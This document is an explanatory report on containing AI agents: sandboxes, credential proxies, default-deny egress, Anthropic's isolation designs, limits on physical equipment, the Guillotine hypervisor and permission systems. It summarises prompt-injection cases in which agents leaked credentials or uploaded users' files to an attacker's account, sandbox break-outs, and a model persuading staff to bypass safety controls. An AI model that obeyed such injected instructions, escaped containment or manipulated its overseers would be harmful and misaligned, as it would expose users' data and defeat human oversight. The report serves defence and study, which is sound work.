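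A minimal virtual machine on a host that holds nothing valuable is the sensible starting point for an agent with strong hacking skills. Trail of Bits also recommends a Linux distribution that delivers security updates quickly, and a fresh environment and time limit for each run. A process sandbox can be enough for a developer who supervises a less capable agent on trusted code. In cases between these two, the operator should consider who else uses the machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* advises against running any untrusted work on a shared kernel because new kernel flaws appear so often.

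Operators can also nest several types of isolation. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company runs agents that practise hacking. A process sandbox sits inside a container, which sits inside a virtual machine on an isolated network. Separate checks inspect tool calls and shell commands. CrowdStrike acknowledges that its command filter recognises only known patterns, so it relies on the outer layers to stop commands the filter misses. The company reports that none of its agents has escaped, which is encouraging, but it is describing its own product, and a buyer would need to know which models it tested and for how long. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complains that companies rarely document sandbox products well enough for anyone to judge how far to trust them.

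### Files the agent can open

Even a perfect sandbox gives an agent access to whatever the operator puts inside it. Virtual machines and containers start with no access to the host's files, and the operator then adds the folders the agent needs. Process sandboxes often start with access to the host's files and then restrict it. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only in the current project folder but read almost the whole computer, including any private keys or saved passwords the user has not specifically blocked. In its documentation, Anthropic therefore calls for limiting both file and network access. An agent that can read a secret and has an open connection can leak the secret, and one that can edit system files may be able to change the settings that limit its connections.

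Read-only access stops an agent from changing files, but the agent can still read any secrets in them. A project folder may contain database passwords in a settings file, access tokens for a code-hosting service or private encryption keys. The safest method is to give the agent copies of only the source files the task requires. Anthropic's guide also suggests an overlay, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so that a person can inspect them before applying them to the real files.

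Operators should be most careful about granting write access to files that other programs will later read. If an agent can edit the script that runs when a user opens a terminal, any code it adds will run outside the sandbox the next time the user opens one. An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to loosen its next sandbox. Operators should make such files read-only, even inside the project folder. They should also check folders after an unattended run, because some Linux sandboxes set their list of protected files at launch and don't add files that the agent creates later.

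A shared folder also connects the sandbox to the host, so the software that shares it is part of the boundary. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) describes an agent in a virtual machine that had one shared folder but read and wrote files across the host Mac. Shortcuts are a common source of mistakes because one inside a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere. The sandbox has to work out where a shortcut leads before it decides whether to allow access.

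File limits don't stop the model's provider from receiving the files an agent is allowed to read. When the agent reads a document, its software sends the text to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. A hospital that wants to keep patient records from the provider has to keep them out of the agent's reach or run the model itself.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs to use a credential but not to see it. Suppose it has to submit code to a private repository. If the operator puts the access key in the sandbox, any program the agent runs could copy it. A proxy, an intermediary program outside the sandbox, can hold the key instead. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key and forwards the request to the repository. An attacker who takes over the agent can still misuse the connection while the agent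 is running, but can't copy the key and use it later from another machine.

Some programs will not start without something that looks like a key, so *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives the virtual machine a meaningless placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to the exact hosts the operator has approved for that key. It also removes the real key from any reply that contains it.

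Credentials can enter a sandbox by accident. Developers often store keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes on to every program it starts. An agent launched from a terminal where these variables are set inherits all the keys, and so do the commands it runs. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a small launcher that starts the agent with a clean set of variables. Cloud servers pose a similar risk because many can request credentials from an internal address called a metadata service. CrowdStrike blocks that address for its agents.

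Least privilege applies to the proxy's key too, and the operator should be able to revoke that key without locking the user out. For example, in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and each session receives its own limited token.

### Refusing egress by default

An operator cannot list every harmful destination on the internet, so the practical rule is to block all egress and permit only what the task needs. The strictest version gives the sandbox no network connection of its own. Its only way out is a local channel to a proxy, which handles each request in this order:

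1. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy to connect to a named host.
2. The proxy compares the name with an allowlist and refuses anything that is not on it.
3. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address itself and rejects private addresses inside the organisation's network.
4. If the request needs a credential, the proxy adds it.
5. The proxy forwards the request and records what it did.

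Looking up the address in step 3 prevents a permitted name from leading to a forbidden machine. The proxy also has to control the lookup because finding an address means sending the name to other servers, and the name itself can carry information out. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs agents in microVMs. The product's allowlist covered web traffic, but the system passed on lookups for any name without checking the list. Tests of default-deny egress should therefore cover lookups as well as web pages.

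Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the website, so an ordinary proxy can read the host's name but not the request. It also has to rely on the name the program gives, which on some large hosting networks may differ from the site that receives the data. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The operator has to install a certificate in the sandbox so that the agent's programs accept this. The proxy then handles passwords and private documents in readable form, which makes it a valuable target and is a reason to keep it simple.

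Once the proxy can read requests, it can apply narrower rules than a list of hosts. *Sandlock* supports rules based on request type and URL path. An operator could let an agent download one project's files from a code-hosting site but refuse uploads to any other project. Even a download request can carry a little data out in its URL, so the operator should also restrict which paths the agent may request.

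Operators often open the network so that agents can get software packages. An agent that writes code may need hundreds of them, and many operators provide a package proxy that fetches them on request. In the July 2026 break-out, the failure was in OpenAI's package proxy, not in the design of its sandboxes. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that agents should instead ask a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only folder. This removes a live connection from the sandbox but slows work whenever the agent needs something unexpected. For routine projects, an operator can avoid most of the delay by preparing the folder in advance.

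An agent that takes over the machine enforcing the proxy's rules can change the allowlist and delete the records. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and its file rules, network rules, credentials and logs in another. The processor's hardware isolates the two from each other and from the host, so the rules should hold even if the agent takes over its own virtual machine and the host is also hostile. In tests on a development board, the prototype reduced file performance and increased the delay for short messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network capacity by half or more. The design still relies on the hardware, its firmware and the second virtual machine being free of exploitable flaws, and it does not prevent an agent from misusing a service that the rules permit.

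### Three products from one company

In May 2026, Anthropic described the separate isolation designs it chose for three products whose users need very different things from an agent.

| | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | A process sandbox on the developer's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
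| Files within reach | Temporary files for one session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing | Folders that the user selects |
| Who judges exceptions | Nobody | The developer | Administrators, who set the limits in advance |
| Main cost | No access to the user's own files | The user must understand commands | Slower start-up and poor visibility for security software |

The claude.ai container exposes the user to the least potential damage because it deletes its files after each session and never touches the user's computer. Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and keeping customers' sessions separate. The design suits a user who wants a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet, but would be of little use to a programmer whose project depends on hundreds of local files and tools.

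Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. It originally asked the developer before changing files or running commands, and Anthropic added a process sandbox after users became careless about approving requests. The sandbox blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a proxy outside the sandbox asks the user about each new domain. Anthropic considers relying on user approval reasonable for developers because they can usually read a command and judge what it will do.

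Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before the sandbox started and before the user had agreed to trust the project. Just opening a stranger's project could therefore have run the stranger's code. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed. The same precaution applies to any agent that loads configuration from a newly downloaded folder.

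Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine whose boundary does not depend on their judgment. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user selects, and the user can make each one read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletion. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside program was authorized to grant it an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model onto the host and left code execution inside.

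Anthropic judged that this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections of any code the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers onto the host, partly because some need to work with other programs there. These servers run outside the virtual machine, so a carelessly chosen server could give an otherwise well-isolated agent access to the user's whole computer. Administrators can decide which servers to allow.

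### Why training is not a boundary

Developers also train models to ignore malicious instructions, but this doesn't replace a strict sandbox, because persistent attackers can still succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, they succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time.

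A 5% success rate is low for one target but not for a large company. If 20 attackers each made 100 attempts on a different employee's agent, and each attacker had an independent 5.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 68%. One success may be enough if the agent holds a valuable credential.

The second problem is that a benchmark covers only certain kinds of attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt's set-up steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

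Anthropic repeated the researcher's one well-written prompt, so the 24 successes do not mean that 96% of such attacks would work. They are also consistent with the benchmark, because training against prompt injection teaches a model to distinguish the user's wishes from instructions in a web page or file. Here the instructions came from the user, who did not realise what they would do, so the model had no conflicting wish to follow. Anthropic compares the agent to a human contractor, who would probably have followed the same script.

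Either a limit on file access or a limit on outbound connections would have stopped the leak on its own. Claude would have had no credentials to send if the sandbox had made the credential file unreadable, and even after Claude had read the file, the request would have failed if the proxy had refused the outside address. An operator should have both limits in case one of them contains a mistake.

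Checking an agent's written answers is a poor substitute for checking its connections. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the previews of web links and ran an agent based on a small open-weight model 480 times. The agent leaked data in about 89% of runs, and checks on its output missed 95% of the successful leaks. A stronger model would probably resist more often, but output checks would still be weak because an agent can send data through a tool and then give the user a normal reply.

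### When a permitted destination leaks data

Egress rules can fail even when the proxy enforces them correctly. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to work, so its allowlist included that domain. The API also lets customers upload files to their accounts. An outside researcher showed that a malicious document in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

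Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a list of destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function available there. For example, a permitted code-hosting site may let an agent download a library, create a public page, post a comment or start a program on the site's servers. Docker similarly warns that an agent could send data out through broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can publish content.

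Anthropic's fix checks whose account each request will use. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests with the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks instructions that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. But an agent with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. A check in a separate protected machine, as in Airlock, would be harder to reach.

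Operators can apply the same approach to their own allowlists by listing the functions the agent needs and the accounts it should use for each domain, then blocking the rest. If a service offers no way to separate a necessary function from a dangerous one, a custom tool may be safer than a direct connection. For instance, a tool that can only fetch the latest invoice can't be used to upload a document to a stranger's account. Any such tool needs a thorough review, however, because Anthropic found that its custom proxy failed while established sandbox software held up well across its products.

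### How much usefulness isolation costs

Operators often loosen a sandbox because the agent keeps failing in it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested how restrictions affect 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three conditions: no restrictions, no administrator rights, and a strict policy. The strict policy allowed access to 205 internet domains, made most files read-only and removed further privileges.

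Every agent did worse under the strict policy, but in different ways. The success rate of the agent running Grok 4.5 fell by 7.1 percentage points, while its cost per task rose by 167%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, costs rose by 16%, but success fell by 18 points. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest fall in success, at 18.3 points. An organisation that chooses an agent by its score without restrictions may therefore pick the wrong one for its own network.

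Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5% without restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strict policy. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, and the remaining restrictions accounted for 1.8. These are averages from one benchmark, but they suggest that an operator who gives up egress control to make an agent more useful may gain very little.

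Preparation could recover some of the loss. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy, agents' success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks where that solution no longer worked but another one did, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before any agent starts work, an operator can run known solutions to typical jobs under a planned policy to see which ones break. If a job needs a program that the agent cannot install, the operator can install it in the sandbox beforehand.

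Operators also need to limit the time and money an agent may spend. The restricted agents rarely gave up and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. In the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined most closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building replacements for tools they could not get. Runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 refused connections. CrowdStrike tells its agents why it has blocked an action so they can look for a permitted way to do the job, which may avoid some of this waste.

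### What security software can no longer see

Companies commonly install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers, where it monitors programs, files and connections for signs of an attack. When businesses evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams found that EDR software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, because the boundary that isolates the agent from the host also blocks the host's security software. The software could detect that a virtual machine was running, but not which programs the agent had started or which files those programs had opened.

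To address this, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards. The logs help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring. A company that has to detect attacks as they happen may prefer to run agents on servers where it can install monitoring software inside each virtual machine. That software would help against ordinary mistakes and malicious packages, but an agent with full control of the virtual machine could switch it off or feed it false information.

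Monitoring from outside the sandbox is harder for an agent to disable. A proxy can record every connection, and the program that shares the host's folders can record every file the agent opens or changes. gVisor also offers runtime monitoring, since the Sentry already handles all system calls from the container. None of these records covers everything an agent does. Airlock's logs, for example, include the files and connections that pass through its second virtual machine, but not the calculations inside the agent's own virtual machine.

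The records need protection from the agent. CrowdStrike writes its log in a supervisor program outside the process sandbox and links the entries so that a later change would be noticeable. Airlock anchors its entries in an external append-only ledger, which preserves earlier entries even if an attacker takes over the machine that wrote them. A security team can also compare the proxy's log with the agent's own history. An upload that appears only in the proxy's log is a reason to stop the agent and inspect its virtual machine.

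## Limiting what physical equipment a model can operate

A sandbox limits the files and networks an agent can reach, but some agents have to control machines, such as a factory furnace or a laboratory robot arm. The sandbox has to let commands to these machines through, so the limits on those commands belong in the equipment and the software that drives it.

These limits also help when a model reaches a machine that nobody meant to connect to it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test that the consulting company Booz Allen ran in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls.

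### From the command to the machine

Suppose a model sends a command to heat a tank. A well-protected system can limit the command or its effects at several points:

1. The model calls a tool. A restricted command set offers only a few, such as "set temperature" and "read temperature", with no way to change the controller's program.
2. A checking program compares the command with bounds on the value, on how fast it may change and on how long it may last.
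3. The ordinary controller turns the heater up or down to reach the target.
4. An independent safety controller with its own sensors shuts off the heater if a reading becomes dangerous.
5. A hardwired interlock, a circuit with no software, blocks the heater under certain conditions. For instance, a switch on the lid can break the circuit whenever the lid is open.
6. A person who sees a problem can press an emergency stop.

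Checks on commands don't help when a heater doesn't follow commands, so the safety controller and the interlock respond to conditions in the tank. They are also harder for a model to defeat. A model that hacks the checking program could loosen the bounds, but it can't rewire a switch. To protect the safety controller as well, it should have no network connection through which anyone could reprogram it.

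An emergency stop works only if someone is nearby and notices the problem in time. Cutting all power can also be dangerous, because a robot arm may drop its load or a cooling pump may stop. The designer has to define a safe state for each machine and make sure the emergency stop puts the machine in that state.

### A reactor with three limits

Suppose a model sets the target temperature of a small chemical reactor. The controller accepts targets from 20 to 80°C and changes the target by at most 2°C a minute. A separate thermostat, with its own sensor, cuts power to the heater at 90°C.

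| Fault | Range of 20 to 80°C | Limit of 2°C a minute | Thermostat at 90°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asks for 800°C instead of 80°C | Refuses the command | Not needed | Not needed |
| The model asks for a jump from 30 to 70°C | No effect | Spreads the change over 20 minutes | No effect |
| The heater stays on after the controller turns it off | No effect | No effect | Cuts the power |
| The controller's sensor reads 15°C too low at a target of 80°C | No effect | No effect | Cuts the power before the reactor reaches 95°C |
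| The same sensor reads 5°C too low | No effect | No effect | No effect; the reactor settles at 85°C |
| The model holds 75°C for ten hours when the recipe allows 30 minutes | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The thermostat catches the 15-degree error only because it has its own sensor. If it shared the controller's sensor, it would read 80°C when the reactor was at 95°C. The thermostat controls only the heater. If the chemicals produce enough heat by themselves, the temperature will keep rising after the heater turns off, so the reactor will also need emergency cooling or a pressure relief valve.

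The ten-hour hold passes all three limits because each one applies to a single moment or a short change, while the harm builds up over hours. The chemicals may slowly break down and release gas, for example. The operator could add a rule that the reactor may spend no more than 45 minutes above 70°C in any batch. The rule should count the total time, because if the timer restarted whenever the temperature fell below 70°C, the model could cool the reactor to 69°C for a minute and then heat it for another 45. The right limit depends on what is in the reactor, so someone has to set it for each recipe.

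An expiry time on every command helps if the model crashes or loses its connection, because the controller can return to a safe temperature when the last command expires. It doesn't help if the model keeps renewing a bad command.

The fixed limit of 2°C a minute is crude too, because it allows the reactor to heat as fast at 79°C as at 30°C. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed framework for automated laboratories, uses a control barrier function, which tightens the limit as a system approaches the edge of its safe region. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. For the reactor's upper limit, h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature. The controller then enforces:

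dh/dt ≥ −γh, which here means dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

If the designer sets γ to 0.1 per minute, the reactor can heat by at most 2°C a minute at 60°C, 0.5°C a minute at 75°C and 0.1°C a minute at 79°C. When the model commands faster heating, the controller carries out the closest command that satisfies the rule. The guarantee depends on accurate sensors and a good mathematical description of how the reactor heats up. The rule would not prevent the ten-hour hold unless the designer also included accumulated time at high temperature in it.

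### Robots and automated laboratories

Industrial robots already have many of these protections. A robot in a fenced cell commonly stops when someone opens the gate, and robots that work beside people have limits on speed and force. Engineers designed these protections for robots that repeat fixed programs. A language model can produce a new sequence of movements each time, so laboratories are adding checks on the sequence.

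*LabEvolver* (2026) checks whether each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For example, it would stop a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while still holding a test tube. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing a substance with bleach, into checks that run during the experiment. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) simulates each procedure first and tests it against limits on container volume, stirring speed and chemical compatibility. Such outside checks are necessary because current models still have significant deficiencies in interpreting complex risks, according to *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory safety.

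In the most thoroughly tested example, from quantum physics, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own programs for a trapped-ion experiment (*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*). A filter runs each program in a simulator on a separate computer, lists every hardware operation and compares it with bounds for each device. If every operation is within bounds, the filter issues a single-use token for exactly that program, and the hardware accepts nothing without a token. Actions that could cause irreversible damage need a token from a person.

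Two dangerous devices are off limits to the agent. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen valve or its high-voltage line. The oven that supplies atoms has a separate power supply, and the agent has no interface to it. Leaving out the interface is the stronger protection because it does not depend on the filter detecting a forbidden command.

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own system with 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, and it approved all 631 realistic calibration programs in a control set. The tests also revealed several gaps:

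- A program can express a forbidden operation in an unusual form that the first check does not recognise.
- The simulator does not reproduce every feature of the devices, so the real hardware may behave differently.
- One tool for scanning files could run a program before the filter had reviewed it.
- The filter checks only the limits the operator has entered. Several lasers could each stay within bounds while their combined power was too high, unless the operator had also set a combined limit.

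The simulator also follows only one path through a program. It always returns a count of zero for light from the ions, so it would miss a dangerous command that runs only when the count is higher. The filter is meant to reject programs that branch in this way, but it can't recognise all of them. Like the reactor's controller, it can also approve a sequence that makes no scientific sense, as long as every value is allowed. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes honest mistakes, and these weaknesses are acceptable for that purpose. A hostile agent would require stricter controls, and the team plans to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code.

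### The 2025 guidance for industrial systems

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The main international guidance on AI in OT is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

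CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. In the reactor example, this means a model may propose a temperature but should have no part in deciding when the thermostat cuts the power. According to CISA, language models typically work in a company's business systems, often on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines.

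CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Human involvement is practical for a slow process like the reactor, but a person can't approve each movement of a fast machine. Its operator has to approve the bounds in advance and rely on automatic checks. Operators should also log the AI's actions under a separate identity so investigators can tell them apart from a person's.

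If the AI fails, the plant should fall back to ordinary automation or manual control, though manual control may not last long. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). A plant that adds AI should therefore keep its old automatic controller in working order, and staff should practise running the plant without the model.

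### Reading sensors without sending commands

Many industrial uses of AI need only data. A model that predicts when a pump will fail has to read the pump's vibration and temperature but doesn't need to control the pump. CISA recommends that the plant push such data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no lasting access to the plant's network. It also recommends one-way transfers for data that goes to business networks.

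The strongest one-way link is a data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* defines as a device that allows data to travel in only one direction. Waterfall Security, which sells such devices, describes a design with a laser on one circuit board and a light sensor on another. The sensor's board has no laser, so it can't send anything back, even if an attacker controls all the software. An ordinary push connection is weaker because the network still carries replies, and a flaw in the software that handles them could let an attacker in.

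Most network software relies on replies, so a data diode needs extra programs that simulate the missing side of the exchange. A trial described by SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, found that diodes could handle several common communication standards. Some projects needed extra equipment to convert their data, and some produced more data than the devices could carry. Staff had been collecting hard drives in person, sometimes with data six months old, and streaming the data continuously through a diode could still cost less than one such trip.

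A data diode protects only the connection it sits on. If a supplier can also log in over the internet for maintenance, a model that obtains the supplier's password can bypass the diode. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It recommends asking suppliers whether the device can work without one and whether the operator can turn the AI off.

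The model can still influence the plant through its advice. If it wrongly reports that a pump is healthy, staff may skip a repair. They need another way to check important recommendations, such as a separate gauge or an inspection of the pump.

### Ordering physical work from someone else

An agent can have physical effects without controlling any equipment itself. With a web browser and a payment account, it could order custom DNA from a synthesis company or hire a contract laboratory to run an experiment. The agent's operator can require approval for every order or permit orders only from certain suppliers. But these limits don't help if the operator intends harm, or if someone is running a stolen or downloaded model. The synthesis company or laboratory is then the last party that can refuse the order, so it has to screen it.

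A DNA synthesis company can compare the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and have a specialist examine any match. It also needs to check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order, because a vaccine researcher may need a sequence that the company should refuse to sell to a stranger. If an AI agent places the order, the company should identify a person or organisation responsible for it, since a convincing email is weak evidence that the order is legitimate.

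A company that screens orders but sees only its own may not recognise a dangerous project if the customer divides the work among several suppliers. A customer can also look for a supplier with weaker checks, so careful companies protect the public less if their competitors don't screen. A customer with a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory doesn't need an outside provider, so no screening happens unless the machine does it.

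Contract laboratories have a harder job because a list of instructions is more difficult to compare with a database than a DNA sequence is. Staff need to ask what the experiment will produce and what the customer will do with it. A laboratory that performs only one routine step may see nothing suspicious, so it should ask about the whole project before accepting unusual work.

### Guillotine's separate hardware

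*Guillotine* applies physical limits to the computer that runs the model. In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the hypervisor share processors, which can let the guest learn about the hypervisor from small differences in timing. *Guillotine* proposes separate processor cores and memory for each. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause the model, turn it off and inspect its memory. The hypervisor's cores also prevent the model from creating new executable code.

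The model can reach a network, a storage device, a GPU or an industrial machine only through a "port" that the hypervisor controls. The model writes a request in shared memory and signals the hypervisor, which checks the request, contacts the device and writes the result to the shared memory. The hypervisor also limits how often the model can signal, so the model can't overwhelm it with requests.

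The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works through its permitted ports |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but stays on for inspection |
| Offline | Switches turn off the processors and disconnect power and network cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them |
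| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

The hypervisor and the administrators' console regularly exchange signals, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them. This can disconnect a model by accident. If the model is running a reactor, the reactor's own controller has to detect the disconnection and put the reactor in a safe state.

*Guillotine* is a design from a 2025 workshop paper, with no prototype and no measurements of speed or cost. Some of its parts already exist, including tamper-resistant enclosures, attestation and small operating-system kernels mathematically proven correct, but the special processors and the complete hypervisor do not. The design also relies on a detector that recognises a misbehaving model, but leaves open how to build a reliable one. Routing GPU requests through the hypervisor could slow a large model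 considerably.

Physical disconnection is much closer to practical use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives data-centre controls such as kill switches for chips its highest rating for technical readiness, meaning no technological hurdles remain. It gives its lowest rating to controls built into the chips themselves. A company can install switches that disconnect a data centre's cables without waiting for *Guillotine*'s processors.

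### People who act for the model

A model with no access to a machine can ask a person to operate it. It might tell a technician that the reactor's thermostat is faulty and that bypassing it would save an expensive batch. The technician might believe this, or might help for money or out of sympathy. Unlike a player in the AI-box games, a real employee may not realise the request is dangerous.

*Guillotine* proposes a vote to limit this risk. Seven administrators control the isolation level, and at least five must agree to relax it, but only three to tighten it. If three administrators resist persuasion, the other four can't relax the level, and those three can still tighten it. If each administrator independently had a 10% chance of being persuaded, the chance of five or more being persuaded would be about 0.02%, rising to about 23% if each had a 50% chance. But the administrators are unlikely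 to be independent, since one convincing false report could mislead all of them.

Approval rules work better if the people who approve a request have not talked to the model and can check its claims some other way. In the thermostat case, a second engineer could measure the temperature with a separate instrument before anyone touched the wiring. Each approval should also cover only one action. In the system built by Wang and colleagues, a person can issue a token that allows the same operation several times, so one mistaken approval could have repeated effects until someone revokes the token.

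Requiring a vote doesn't stop people from misusing access they already have. For example, a technician with a key to the control cabinet can bypass the thermostat without asking for approval. The company can require two keys held by different people and use seals that show when someone has opened the cabinet. *Guillotine* calls for regular inspections to find equipment that a model has persuaded someone to alter or add. Inspections may come too late to prevent harm, and they don't cover customers who follow a model's instructions at home with their own equipment.

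## Granting and revoking permissions for people and agents

Most limits on people and models are permissions, although walls, wires and separate processors enforce some. A permission is a rule that a program checks when a person or an agent asks to do something, such as read a checkpoint or open a network connection. One permission system can handle both inbound and outbound containment. For example, RAND's baseline controls for models that a company uses internally cover who may use a model's interface and which internal services the model may reach.

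### What a permission has to specify

Each permission should name an actor, an action, a resource, the conditions and an expiry time. For example, an agent (the actor) may start training jobs (the action) on one model's weights (the resource), using at most 64 chips (the condition), until six o'clock (the expiry). Leaving one of these out can allow more than intended. Without a named resource, the agent could train any model, and without an expiry time, it would keep its access after the project ended. The system should refuse any request that no permission covers.

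Permissions should be checked on every request, because circumstances change while an agent works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a customer-support agent that received broad access when it started. An attacker then took over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. The agent kept relying on the earlier permission decisions, so the attacker could reach account functions that should have required a new check.

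### Roles, attributes and tokens

Permission systems use three main methods to decide whether to allow a request.

| Method | How the system decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | It looks up the actor's job, such as "training engineer" | Easy to understand and review | The role includes permissions the current task doesn't need |
| Attribute | It compares facts about the actor, the resource and the situation | It can allow one task and refuse a similar one | Wrong or outdated facts lead to wrong decisions |
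| Unforgeable token | It accepts anyone who presents a valid token for that action and resource | An agent can receive a single permission | A thief may be able to use a copied token |

Giving a broad role to an agent is riskier than giving it to a person. An engineer may never use most of the permissions in a role, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try all of them. Rules based on attributes can be narrower. For instance, a rule can allow an agent to use a dataset only if both belong to the same project. Anyone who can edit the attributes can grant access under such rules, so changes to attributes need as much protection as changes to permissions.

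A token is unforgeable if its issuer signs it or if it is too long to guess. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that an ordinary token does not prove who is presenting it. Newer standards can tie a token to a private key, so a thief needs both the token and the key. This helps only if the thief can't copy the key from the same place as the token, which is another reason to keep keys in a proxy outside the sandbox.

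The three methods work well together. A role can limit what an agent may ever do, attributes can determine whether a particular request is acceptable, and a token valid for a few minutes can convey that decision to the service.

### Whose rights an agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as its user. The agent can then do everything the user can do, its actions appear in the logs as the user's, and the company can't withdraw its access without locking the user out. According to NIST, people commonly share their credentials with agents anyway.

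NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and want systems to refuse any unregistered agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, likewise calls for distinct identities that companies manage from creation to retirement. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture.

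A separate identity makes an agent's actions traceable, but the company still has to decide what the agent may do for each user. A sensible rule is to allow only the access that the agent and the user both have and that the task requires. Suppose a user can read salary records and project files, while the agent can read project files and everyone's calendars. If the user asks for a project summary, the agent should be able to read only that project's files. This prevents the agent from reading salary records on the user's behalf and the user from seeing other people's calendars through the agent.

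Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance what a task will require. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish it for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. They propose a NIST project to build and document an example system from existing standards. These include OAuth, which governs how services issue and accept tokens, SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out unknown agents from outside.

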